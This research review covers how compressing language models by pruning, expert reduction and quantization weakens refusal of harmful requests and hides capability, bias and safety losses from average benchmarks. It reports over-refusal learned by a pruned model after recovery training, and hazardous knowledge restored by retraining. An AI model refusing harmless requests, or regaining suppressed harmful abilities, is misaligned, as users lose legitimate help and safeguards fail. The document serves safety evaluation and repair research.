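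Two people then labelled 587 responses without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and agreed on 97.3%. By their labels, Qwen1.5's harmful answers increased by 13.6 points when only clearly harmful answers counted, and by 17.0 points when partial answers counted too. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, clearly harmful answers increased by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. Llama Guard treats most vague or incomplete answers as harmful, and running fewer experts produced more of those. The result for Qwen1.5 is therefore solid, while the one for DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on how much a partial answer matters. Nobody checked OLMoE's answers by hand.

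Incoherent output does not explain the three increases, because none of the newly harmful answers consisted mostly of repeated phrases. It did distort the results at a more extreme setting, with only two of eight experts running. Qwen3's apparent rate of answering plain harmful requests rose by 30.3 points, but nearly half of the outputs newly classified as harmful were repetitive. Under a second classifier, which requires an answer to carry out the request in some real way, the increase was only 1.5 points. The model had also lost half its MMLU score at this setting, so its developer would have noticed the damage anyway.

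### Why the first tokens matter

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If an answer opens with an apology, the model usually goes on to refuse, but after a heading for a list of instructions it usually gives them. A small change in the model's computation can therefore change the whole answer if it affects the opening.

When Qwen1.5 ran fewer experts, 101 answers changed from safe to harmful and 14 changed from harmful to safe. Of the 101, 92 differed from the original answer at the first token. Potraghloo and colleagues then reduced the number of experts only while the model read the prompt and wrote its first token. This reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful compliance on Qwen1.5 and 62% on OLMoE. When they instead reduced the number only after the first token, the increase almost disappeared on all three affected models.

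They also looked at what had changed inside the model. Earlier research had found that refusal in many models depends largely on one direction in the internal representation, called the refusal direction. Researchers estimate it by subtracting one average from another:

*r* = mean representation of harmful requests − mean representation of harmless requests

The further a request's representation lies along *r*, the more likely the model is to refuse. Running fewer experts moved the representation of harmful requests back towards the harmless side. Restoring its original position along *r*, with everything else unchanged, removed 97% of the increase due to the first token on Qwen1.5 and 71% on OLMoE. Moving it along random directions had no such effect.

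The repair, called SafeStart, follows from these results. The model runs all its experts while it reads the prompt and writes the first eight tokens, then switches to the smaller number. On Qwen1.5, more than 95% of the generated tokens still use fewer experts, so most of the speed gain remains. The researchers fixed all the settings and then tested the repair on 889 new requests:

| Model | Fewer experts throughout | With SafeStart |
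|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 points | +0.6 |
| OLMoE | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 | +2.6 |

For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the test could not rule out a remaining increase of more than three points, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The repair also protects only an opening that the model writes itself. When the added text dictated the opening, Ling-lite's compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 points without it. DeepSeek-MoE-16B became more compliant only when it ran half its experts, and the first token did not account for that increase.

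### How far the comparison with pruning holds

Running fewer experts removes the dropped experts' contributions from a layer's output and, in models that do not rescale their gate weights, also weakens the total output of the remaining experts. In the four-expert example from Ali and colleagues, running only expert 1 would lower the total gate weight from 0.7 to 0.4. Pruning the model by deleting expert 1 would instead raise the total to 0.83, because the router would recalculate its probabilities over the other three experts and give experts 2 and 3 gate weights of 0.5 and 0.33.

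Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two effects separately and added a third test, in which each layer replaced its lowest-ranked chosen expert with the next one in the ranking, at the same gate weight. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in points.

| Change to each layer | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| All experts, weaker output | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
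| Fewer experts, output strength restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| One expert replaced by the next in line | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

On DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, the missing experts alone had little effect on refusal, which weakens the comparison with pruning. But the replacement test raised harmful compliance on all three models, and it resembles pruning, after which the router replaces a deleted expert with the next-highest-scoring one. The resemblance is inexact because the test replaced only the expert with the smallest gate weight, but did so for every token in every layer. Pruning leaves many tokens unaffected and removes the most important expert for others.

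The researchers also tried real pruning, deleting the 25% of experts with the lowest REAP scores, measured on 512 general conversations. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 30.0 points on Qwen1.5 and 51.9 points on OLMoE. Lasby and colleagues had reported far smaller losses for larger models with better-matched samples, so the researchers left the method out of their comparison because their setup might have been at fault. A loss this large would be easy to notice, so the attempt does not show what milder pruning does to refusal.

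The SafeStart repair cannot help a pruned model because it depends on switching all the experts back on, and pruning has removed some of them.

### Safety data in the usage sample

Direct evidence on pruning comes mostly from models without experts. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from two of Meta's chat models. They used Wanda, the usage-based method for individual weights, with two samples. One contained general instructions, with anything related to safety filtered out. The other contained only harmful requests and Llama-2's refusals of them. For comparison, they also pruned Llama-2 by magnitude, which ignores use.

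They tested each model on 100 harmful requests in several ways, including asking plainly, adding an adversarial ending, and changing the settings for how the model picks its words. The table shows the harmful compliance rates.

| Model | Pruning | Plain requests | Adversarial ending | Altered settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 16% | 9% | 27% |
| | Wanda, refusal sample | 17% | 13% | 26% |
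| | Wanda, general sample | 17% | 24% | 32% |
| | Magnitude | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| | Wanda, refusal sample | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| | Wanda, general sample | 4% | 13% | 12% |

As with Qwen1.5, plain requests revealed little of the damage from pruning by use. After pruning with the general sample, Llama-2 was about as safe as before on plain requests but more than twice as likely to comply when a request had an adversarial ending. The refusal sample prevented most of that loss and lowered general ability only slightly. Average accuracy on the study's five standard tests was 59.5% with the refusal sample and 61.2% with the general one for Llama-2, and 61.4% and 61.7% for Llama-3.

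These results probably overstate how well safety data works, because the refusal sample and the test requests came from the same collection, AdvBench, and were unusually similar. The study also counted any output without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the 60% for magnitude pruning may be gibberish. There were only 100 plain requests, so the difference between 1% and 4% could easily be chance.

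Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to changes in the refusal direction. They compared the direction in each compressed model with the original one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Quantized models scored at least 0.99, while pruned ones scored between 0.34 and 0.90. This fits the general finding that quantization harms refusal less than pruning does, but it does not explain the differences among pruned models. Llama-2 scored 0.35 with the refusal sample and 0.54 with the general one, and Llama-3 scored 0.73 and 0.90 respectively. In both cases, the safer model's direction had changed more. A changed direction may mean only that the model represents harmful requests differently, not that it recognises them less well.

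Their repair, unlike SafeStart, works on a model that has already lost its weights. It changes the matrices *W* that write the output of one layer:

*W*′ = *W* + *α* *r* *r*ᵀ *W*

Here *r* is the refusal direction of the original model and *α* is a small number, 0.01 or 0.02. The change slightly strengthens the part of the layer's output that already points along *r*. For Llama-2 pruned with the general sample, it lowered harmful compliance on requests with an adversarial ending by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. Scores on the general tests changed by at most two points. The developer needs the original model to calculate *r*, and must already suspect that pruning has weakened refusal.

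Pruning can also make a model refuse more. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a pruning method that targets unsafe behaviour and raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. The opening of the answer mattered here too, because the pruned model became less likely to produce the first tokens of an unsafe answer. The effect of pruning on refusal therefore depends on what the developer removes, and it is left to chance when the usage sample contains no harmful requests.

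Evidence about safety data is scarcer for mixture-of-experts models. Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and ERNIE-4.5-21B with different proportions of safety data. Results for methods that remove or merge experts depended heavily on this proportion. Merging experts gave the least stable results, while quantization was generally steadier but not harmless. This supports the view that the usage sample matters for safety behaviour, as it does for Lithuanian and for code. It does not mean that more safety data is always better, since fairness in particular did not change in a consistent direction. Some heavily pruned models looked steadier on fairness benchmarks, although their answers to the same prompts had moved further from the original model's.

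Safety data in the sample may help less when the developer deletes whole layers. Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models, choosing the layers that changed their input least. A sixth of their usage sample came from a pool that mixed harmful and harmless requests, with answers written by the original model. Even so, the models refused only 29% to 51% of harmful requests after pruning, down from 66% to 97% before. A model with 16 layers has few layers to choose from, and each one serves almost every kind of request, so the sample can do little to protect refusal in particular. The loss was noticeable, because the models also lost nearly all their ability in mathematics and in calling software tools.

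Dhoka and colleagues then gave the pruned models recovery training, and here a summary score concealed a large change. The score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it came out almost the same for two very different models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
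| Pruned, then trained without safety data | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

The retrained model answered half of the harmful requests. The original model refused half of the harmless ones, and when the recovery training included safety data written by the original model, the pruned model also learned this over-refusal and rejected 59% of harmless requests. Dhoka and colleagues therefore advise developers to report how often a model answers harmful requests separately from how often it refuses harmless ones.

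## Capabilities that are removed, weakened or only out of reach

Many experiments so far have recorded only whether a pruned model passed a test, but a failure can mean three things. The capability may be removed, with nothing useful left of it. It may be weakened, so that the model still succeeds but less often. Or it may be out of reach, meaning the model still has it but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out.

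Suppose that the original model answers a question in Welsh correctly on 90 of 100 attempts. Three pruned models might then behave as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | Correct with an ordinary prompt | Correct with a worked example in the prompt | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Learns no faster than a model that never had the skill |
| Weakened | 30 of 100 | 35 of 100 | Learns faster |
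| Out of reach | 1 of 100 | 85 of 100 | Learns faster |

A developer who asks each model once will probably see three wrong answers.

### Four tests

Repeated sampling can reveal a weakened capability. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same wrong answer every time. Under sampling, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it may sometimes produce the right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Ten attempts find the right answer 89% of the time if *p* is 20%, and 10% of the time if *p* is 1%. Repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely, since ten random answers to a yes-or-no question almost always include the right one. The developer therefore needs a baseline, such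 as how often sampling finds the right answer to questions that the original model gets wrong under greedy decoding.

An easier answer format, such as multiple choice, shows whether the model can still distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. With four options, a model without the skill scores about 25%.

A worked example in the prompt shows the model what kind of answer to give. If one example restores a skill, the skill was probably only out of reach, although if the task is very simple, the example may have taught the model the skill.

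The most demanding test is to briefly retrain the pruned model on a few examples of the skill, and do the same with a control model that never had it. If the pruned model learns faster, part of the skill remained. Without a control, fast learning may only mean that the skill is easy to learn. A good control is expensive because the developer has to train a similar model on data that leaves the skill out.

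### *The Benchmark Illusion*

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used sampling, answer lists and worked examples to examine how pruning affected Qwen3-8B, a model without experts. They removed half its individual weights with Wanda, using 128 passages of English web text as the usage sample. They tested the pruned model on 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a collection of questions about short passages. The prompt included the passage, so the model had to find the answer there rather than remember it.

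Each question came in two main formats. In one, the model wrote a short answer by greedy decoding. In the other, the researchers took whichever of four options the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Among the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, they counted how often the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer.

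This happened for about 28% of the questions overall, but only 12% of the English ones. The table gives the shares for four other languages and shows how far the pruned model's written answers fell behind the original's, with and without one worked example in the prompt.

| Language | Right option picked but not written | Accuracy lost, no example (points) | Accuracy lost, one example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
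| Russian | 34% | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 | 7.5 |

For these failures, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among about 152,000 possible tokens. Sampling also supports the explanation that pruning moved right answers only slightly down the ranking. On a set of 100 questions per language, greedy accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% after pruning, but the share of questions with a right answer among ten samples barely changed (57.0% before, 56.3% after). Ten samples included a right answer for about 31% of the questions the pruned model got wrong with greedy decoding, compared with about 20% for the original model.

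Some of the Bengali loss is probably real weakening, although the answer lists alone would make Bengali the clearest case of a capability that is only out of reach. One example closed only a quarter of the Bengali gap, and ten samples recovered 12% of the greedy failures, compared with 59% for Swahili.

Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct (39%) and Phi-3-mini (50%), and on a second set of questions (32%). The smaller Qwen3 models did not show it and lost at least as much accuracy at picking options as at writing answers. Balancing the usage sample across the nine languages improved accuracy in both formats, but the difference between them was still about 44 points.

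The scoring may exaggerate the losses. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The researchers count the second answer as wrong because it does not contain the reference answer, although it is only less precise.

### Why multiple-choice tests are too generous

Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 40%, a vague answer 30%, and three wrong answers 1% each. Pruning lowers the right answer to 20% and leaves the other four unchanged. If the model always writes its most likely answer, it now writes the vague one, so a user no longer sees the right answer. Its score on a multiple-choice test does not change, because the test compares the right answer only with the three wrong ones, which are still less likely, and not with everything else the model could write.

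The results of Wen and colleagues follow this pattern. Of the accuracy that could be lost in each format, pruning removed 21% when the model wrote its own answer, 10% when it wrote an answer after seeing the options, and 5% when the researchers compared the options' probabilities. The options were also fairly easy to tell apart, because the wrong ones were answers to other questions and so the right one was probably often the only one that appeared in the passage. Using wrong options with similar spelling made little difference, but these also came from other questions.

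Comparing probabilities also doesn't test whether the model can follow instructions, which may be the first ability to fail. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed increasing shares of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 30% removed, its instruction-following score had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and it could rarely produce output in a required data format. Its knowledge and reasoning scores fell more slowly and were still above half their original level with 50% removed. The researchers suggest that much of the apparent loss in subjects such as mathematics is a failure to respond coherently.

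Multiple-choice scores are not always the last to fall, as Qwen3's losses after pruning with a code sample showed. Multiple choice is more lenient than another format of the same question, but not necessarily more lenient than a test of a different skill.

### What recovery training restores

If pruning often leaves capabilities weakened or out of reach, a little further training should bring many of them back. Hyeon and Do tested this in *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) on two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They removed between a quarter and half of the expert weights, by pruning in half the cases and merging experts in the rest. Then they trained all the remaining weights once on 3,000 short web passages from C4.

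| Kind of test | Original | Compressed | After recovery training | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning and reading | 45.1% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 96% |
| Multiple choice | 53.0% | 47.2% | 51.5% | 75% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% | 65% |
| Mathematics | 41.2% | 28.9% | 29.7% | 6% |
| Coding | 37.4% | 24.3% | 23.8% | None |
| All 28 tests | 48.4% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 37% |

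Considered separately, the pruned models regained 36% of what they had lost across all tests, but became slightly worse at mathematics and coding. C4 contains little code, so training on it could not directly restore coding.

Part of the recovery was in fluency, which is not evidence that the underlying knowledge has returned. Before the training, some models repeated tokens or produced broken words. In an example from Hyeon and Do, a pruned Gemma model wrote a fluent explanation of gravity after the training, but it said of a ball that "if you throw it up, it stays in the sky".

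Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, used training data closer to the target skill. Jha kept only a quarter of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using REAP to choose them, and then trained the pruned model on the original model's answers to the prompts in the usage sample. That sample was about 70% coding and 30% general. Jha froze the remaining experts and trained only the routers and the parts of the model that every token uses.

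| Measure | Original | Pruned | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164 programming problems) | 89.0% | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| MBPP+ (378 programming problems) | 77.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Perplexity on code (lower is better) | 5.38 | 5.45 | 4.85 |
| Perplexity on general chat | 5.20 | 30.92 | 9.4 |

The retrained model had lower perplexity than the original on code resembling the sample, but it solved fewer problems. A developer who checked only that perplexity would have thought the retrained model was better than the original. Retraining also changed which problems the model could solve, adding 43 and removing 24.

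Jha's other results suggest that pruning weakened the coding skill rather than removed it. If pruning had deleted experts needed for particular problems, the original model should have relied on those experts much more for the problems the pruned model failed than for those it solved. The difference was only one percentage point of gate weight, which could be chance. Letting the models try again after seeing the failed test also helped the pruned model 3.9 points more than it helped the original.

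Larger repairs are possible with more training or a narrower goal. Martin and colleagues deleted 22 of 32 experts per layer from GPT-OSS-20B, then regained more than half of the lost translation quality with 10,000 examples. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of Qwen3-8B's weights, which cut its score on the AIME mathematics competition from 61.4% to 2.2%. Training the pruned model in two stages, with guidance from the original model, raised the score to 41.7%.

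Jiang and colleagues measured how far the pruned model's prediction for each token was from the original model's. After pruning, the worst-affected fifth of tokens accounted for about 82% of the total difference. Training reduced the difference on these tokens by 70%, but they still accounted for 69% of what remained.

### Training again on the same sample

Recovery training on the usage sample has no direct reason to restore what the sample leaves out. Suppose that 99% of a service's requests are in English and 1% in Lithuanian, and that the sample happens to be entirely English. The developer prunes the model with this sample and then trains the pruned model on it. The results might look like this:

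| Requests | Original | Pruned | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Lithuanian | 90% | 20% | 22% |
| Average over all requests | 90% | 79.4% | 88.3% |

Average performance has regained 84% of its loss, while performance in Lithuanian has regained 3%. Training reduces the average error on the sample, which doesn't include errors in Lithuanian. Performance in Lithuanian may still improve if it depends on damaged parts that English also uses. It may also get worse, just as fine-tuning on clean data weakened backdoors that shared neurons with the normal task.

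*IteRABRe* (2025) deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and gave the model recovery training only in English. Compared with pruning alone, the training improved performance by about 8% in English and 2% on average in other languages. Hindi and Urdu gained less than 1%, and Chinese ended up worse than without the training.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, tested how the range of tasks used in retraining affects recovery in a much smaller network, which steers a simulated car. They deleted more than 90% of its weights, choosing them by the strength of each unit's connections rather than by use, and the network then failed all five driving tasks. They retrained it to imitate the original on either a narrow or a balanced range of tasks, with the same method and amount of training. The narrow training restored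 only part of the lost ability, while the balanced training restored all five tasks. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers then made the retrained network fail some tasks again, although the unpruned network passed all five after the same step.

A pruned model's average score after recovery training gives developers almost no information about which experts were removed. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B lost a quarter of its experts and then received recovery training. It kept 97.7% of its original performance on average when REAP chose which experts to remove, and 95.4% when the choice was random.

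### How quickly models relearn

Some pruned skills return after brief retraining. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then deleted the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. Its score for finding names fell from 0.937 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Much of the deleted neurons' function moved to neurons in earlier layers, often ones that had already responded to similar words.

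This does not show that the skill survived the pruning, because the pruned model may have relearned an easy task. The model needed only three passes to learn the task originally, and the experiment had no control model that had never learned it.

*UNO* (2025) describes deliberate attempts to make image generators forget a kind of image, and compares these generators with models retrained without those images. After the same brief training, the generators of handwritten digits regained less of the forgotten material than the retrained models learned, so there was no sign that any of it had survived. The generators of faces regained more, so the material had only been out of reach.

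Deleting parts of a model can truly remove a capability if training has concentrated the capability in those parts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a training method that steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a removable set of weights. After those weights were removed, the model needed as many training steps to relearn the subject as a model whose training data had been strictly filtered to exclude it. Usage-based pruning does not first concentrate a capability in one place, so a developer cannot assume the same result.

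### Choosing a repair

A user who gets no usable answer in Swahili cannot tell whether the skill is removed, weakened or out of reach, but the developer needs to know because each needs a different repair. If the skill is out of reach, a worked example in every prompt or brief training on following instructions may be enough. Salim and colleagues found that general instruction data restored slightly more performance than mathematics data did, even on mathematics, though the average gains were only about one point. A weakened skill needs training on examples of that skill, or milder pruning. If the skill is removed, the surest repair is to put the deleted experts back and prune again with a sample that exercises it. Otherwise the developer has to teach the skill from the beginning, and the smaller model may not have room for it.

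A pruned model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may look safer than the original, but someone else might still recover that knowledge with more samples, better prompts or further training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that brief retraining partly restored harmful abilities that pruning had suppressed.

Ordinary recovery training can have this effect unintentionally. Hyeon and Do also gave their models WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Compression lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 43.7%, and training on about 1,000 passages of general web text raised it to 47.7%. Some of that rise may only reflect the models' general improvement at multiple-choice questions. During the same training, their score for following instructions fell from 76.1% to 72.0%.

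## How an unchanged average can hide a loss

A developer can choose a repair only after noticing that the pruned model has lost something. Premise 4 of the argument for silent loss is that the developer's tests before release do not exercise the lost capability. Most of these tests are aggregate benchmarks, which average scores over many items. The average can stay almost the same after a loss because too few items need the lost capability, improvements on other items cancel the loss, or no item needs the capability at all. Only the last case fits premise 4 exactly, but a developer who looks only at the average will miss the loss in all three.

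### Too few items

Suppose that 5 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU need a particular skill, and that the original model answers all five correctly. If a pruned model loses the skill completely and gets all five wrong, its score falls by 5/14,000, or 0.04 points. The score also has a sampling error, because another set of 14,000 similar questions would give a slightly different result. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is

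√(0.8 × 0.2 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0034, or 0.34 points

This is more than nine times the loss. The loss would reach two standard errors only if about 95 questions required the skill.

Dilution can hide much larger losses when a test mixes easy and hard items. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) used REAP to delete a quarter of the experts in Google's Gemma-4-26B. Accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems fell only from 96.4% to 95.6%, but accuracy on the AIME competition fell by more than half, from 75.6% to 35.6%. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and AIME has 30, so pooling them into one mathematics test would show a drop only from 95.9% to 94.3%.

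Averaging the scores of separate benchmarks gives the small ones more weight, but it still dilutes a loss on any one of them. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues pruned gpt-oss-20b in the same way, the average over 11 benchmarks fell by 4.5 points. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 16.8 points, while accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by 1.7 points.

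### Gains that cancel losses

Two models can have the same accuracy without answering the same questions correctly. A question is a flip if compression changes the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models, mostly to study quantization.

The change in accuracy is the share of right answers gained minus the share lost, while the flip rate is the sum of the two. Anyone who knows both figures can therefore work out the losses:

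lost = (flips − change in accuracy) / 2

The table does this for four tests of Llama-2 chat models with weights stored in 4 bits. PIQA consists of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Model and test | Original accuracy | Change (points) | Flips | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PIQA | 77.2% | 0.0 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 47.2% | −1.5 | 10.7% | 6.1% | 4.6% |
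| 70B, MMLU | 63.2% | −0.8 | 5.7% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| 70B, GSM8K | 43.3% | +0.9 | 18.3% | 8.7% | 9.6% |

PIQA has 1,838 questions, so the 7-billion-weight model lost 56 right answers and gained 56 others. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy usually changed by less than two points, while as many as 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the multiple-choice totals by 20% to 40%.

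Dutta and colleagues also tested pruning, though on fewer models. As they removed more of Llama-2-13B's weights with Wanda, or more of its last layers, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, but the flip rate rose steadily.

Gains and losses balance even though, with four options, every change to a right answer is a loss and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer is a gain. This happens because models are less confident in their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's top option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. After 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance, because the remaining options were not equally likely.

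Later work supports this account. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies, some of them pruned by Wanda, by magnitude or by layer. Where the two most likely next tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it (50.4% of the time in the median copy). Felicio also notes that in 2021 Xu and colleagues defined a similar measure, label loyalty, for an older kind of language model.

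Many flips are therefore close calls, not lost skills. Dutta and colleagues treat flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not matter to users. They found some sign that it does matter when GPT-4, as a judge, rated the conversations of most quantized versions of Llama-2-70B about 5% lower than the original's, although MMLU accuracy was within one point. Smaller models' ratings sometimes rose after quantization, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the judging. As in the refusal experiments, some answers also change between runs of the same uncompressed model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a compression study that uses flips as its main measure and accuracy as a weaker one, therefore includes reruns of the uncompressed model to count the flips that occur without compression.

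When gains and losses cancel out, the average hides a real loss if the lost answers have something in common that the gained answers lack. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) examined 50 quantized models on 13 social bias tests. Even where a model's overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of its responses flipped between biased and unbiased. Bias grew by up to 18.6% for some social groups and shrank by up to 14.1% for others, so the overall scores were misleadingly neutral.

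The loss of a rare skill is even harder to notice among the flips. If 6% of MMLU's 14,000 outcomes flip, 840 answers change, and only five of them belong to the lost skill.

### Losses that no item tests

A larger benchmark does not help if none of its items calls for the capability. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, studied one such capability, following a written procedure. They compressed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and applied three common acceptance checks:

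- perplexity of at most 1.15 times the original's;
- accuracy on 513 MMLU questions within the original's margin of error;
- similar outputs from the layers of both models when the input is random numbers.

They then gave each model two made-up operating procedures, each with ten steps and a conditional eleventh, and asked for the exact steps of one. They counted the steps in the answer that did not belong to that procedure. They used this test to compare magnitude pruning with low-rank approximation, which replaces a matrix of weights with the product of two smaller matrices.

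| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps per answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank | 1.07 | 1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| | Magnitude pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| | Magnitude pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, mild | 1.09 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
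| | Low-rank, stronger | 1.29 | 1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| | Magnitude pruning | 1.29 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |

The low-rank version of Mistral passed the checks but added almost two false steps to each answer. Qwen and Llama are weaker examples, because Qwen's perplexity was slightly over the limit of 1.15 and Llama invented many steps only after its perplexity had clearly failed the check. Kennedy and Kennedy found almost no such effect from magnitude pruning, and they did not test usage-based pruning. Their experiment therefore supports premise 4 as a point about testing, but it is not evidence that pruning causes this fault.

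The MMLU check was also too small to reveal much. It had nine questions on each of 57 subjects, so losing a whole subject would lower the score by at most 1.8 points. That is less than the standard error, which is about 2.2 points for 513 questions at 60% accuracy.

Ordinary performance tests contain no harmful requests either, so they can miss a loss of the ability to refuse them. Von Rad and colleagues reported a near-zero correlation between performance and safety, based on results like those below, which are shown as percentages of the original model's score. GPTQ is a quantization method, and the other two methods remove half the weights.

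| Model | Method | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda | 83.7% | 40.2% | 100.7% |
| | SparseGPT | 85.5% | 47.5% | 100.9% |
| | GPTQ | 99.9% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda | 90.4% | 79.2% | 76.7% |
| | SparseGPT | 93.4% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The pruned Llama models lost more than half their reasoning score but none of their safety score. The pruned Qwen models kept over three quarters of their reasoning score but lost more than a fifth of their safety score. Fairness and privacy had no significant correlation with performance either (0.36 and 0.33), whereas truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with it (0.73 to 0.90).

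With only 17 combinations from two original models, a moderate correlation between performance and safety could easily go undetected. The safety score also averages resistance to adversarial prompts, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests, so a rise in one can offset a fall in another.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found more extreme cases. Of 45 quantized versions of six models, nine lost at most two points of text quality or gained some, while their refusal rates for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose answers became 8.5 points more similar to the reference answers while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. A developer who ran safety tests only on models with suspicious quality scores would probably have approved this version.

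A study of social bias provides comparable evidence about usage-based pruning. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) used 12,148 questions that ask which of several people fits a description but give too little information to decide. The right answer is that one cannot tell, and the study counted how often a model chose the stereotyped answer instead. It compared random pruning, magnitude pruning and Wanda at four levels, from 10% to 70% of the weights, and asked every question five times. Wanda measured use on 128 passages of web text. The table shows its results with half the weights removed.

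| Model | Rise in perplexity | Stereotyped answers, original | Stereotyped answers, pruned | Newly biased questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 41.1% |

The last column gives the share of questions that the pruned model answered with the stereotype at least once, counting only questions that the original model never answered that way in five attempts. Ranking the three models by their rise in perplexity gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by increase in bias, and the model with the smallest rise in perplexity had by far the largest increase in bias. The results for Phi also show cancellation, since its overall share of stereotyped answers fell slightly even though about 800 questions became newly biased.

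Rath and Maliakkal conclude that activation-aware pruning is more dangerous than cruder methods because it keeps the model fluent while making it more biased. For Mistral at this level, the comparison supports them:

| Pruning of Mistral-7B, half the weights | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 28% |
| Wanda | 4.52 | 52% |
| Magnitude | 6.29 | 41% |
| Random | 97,849 | 33% |

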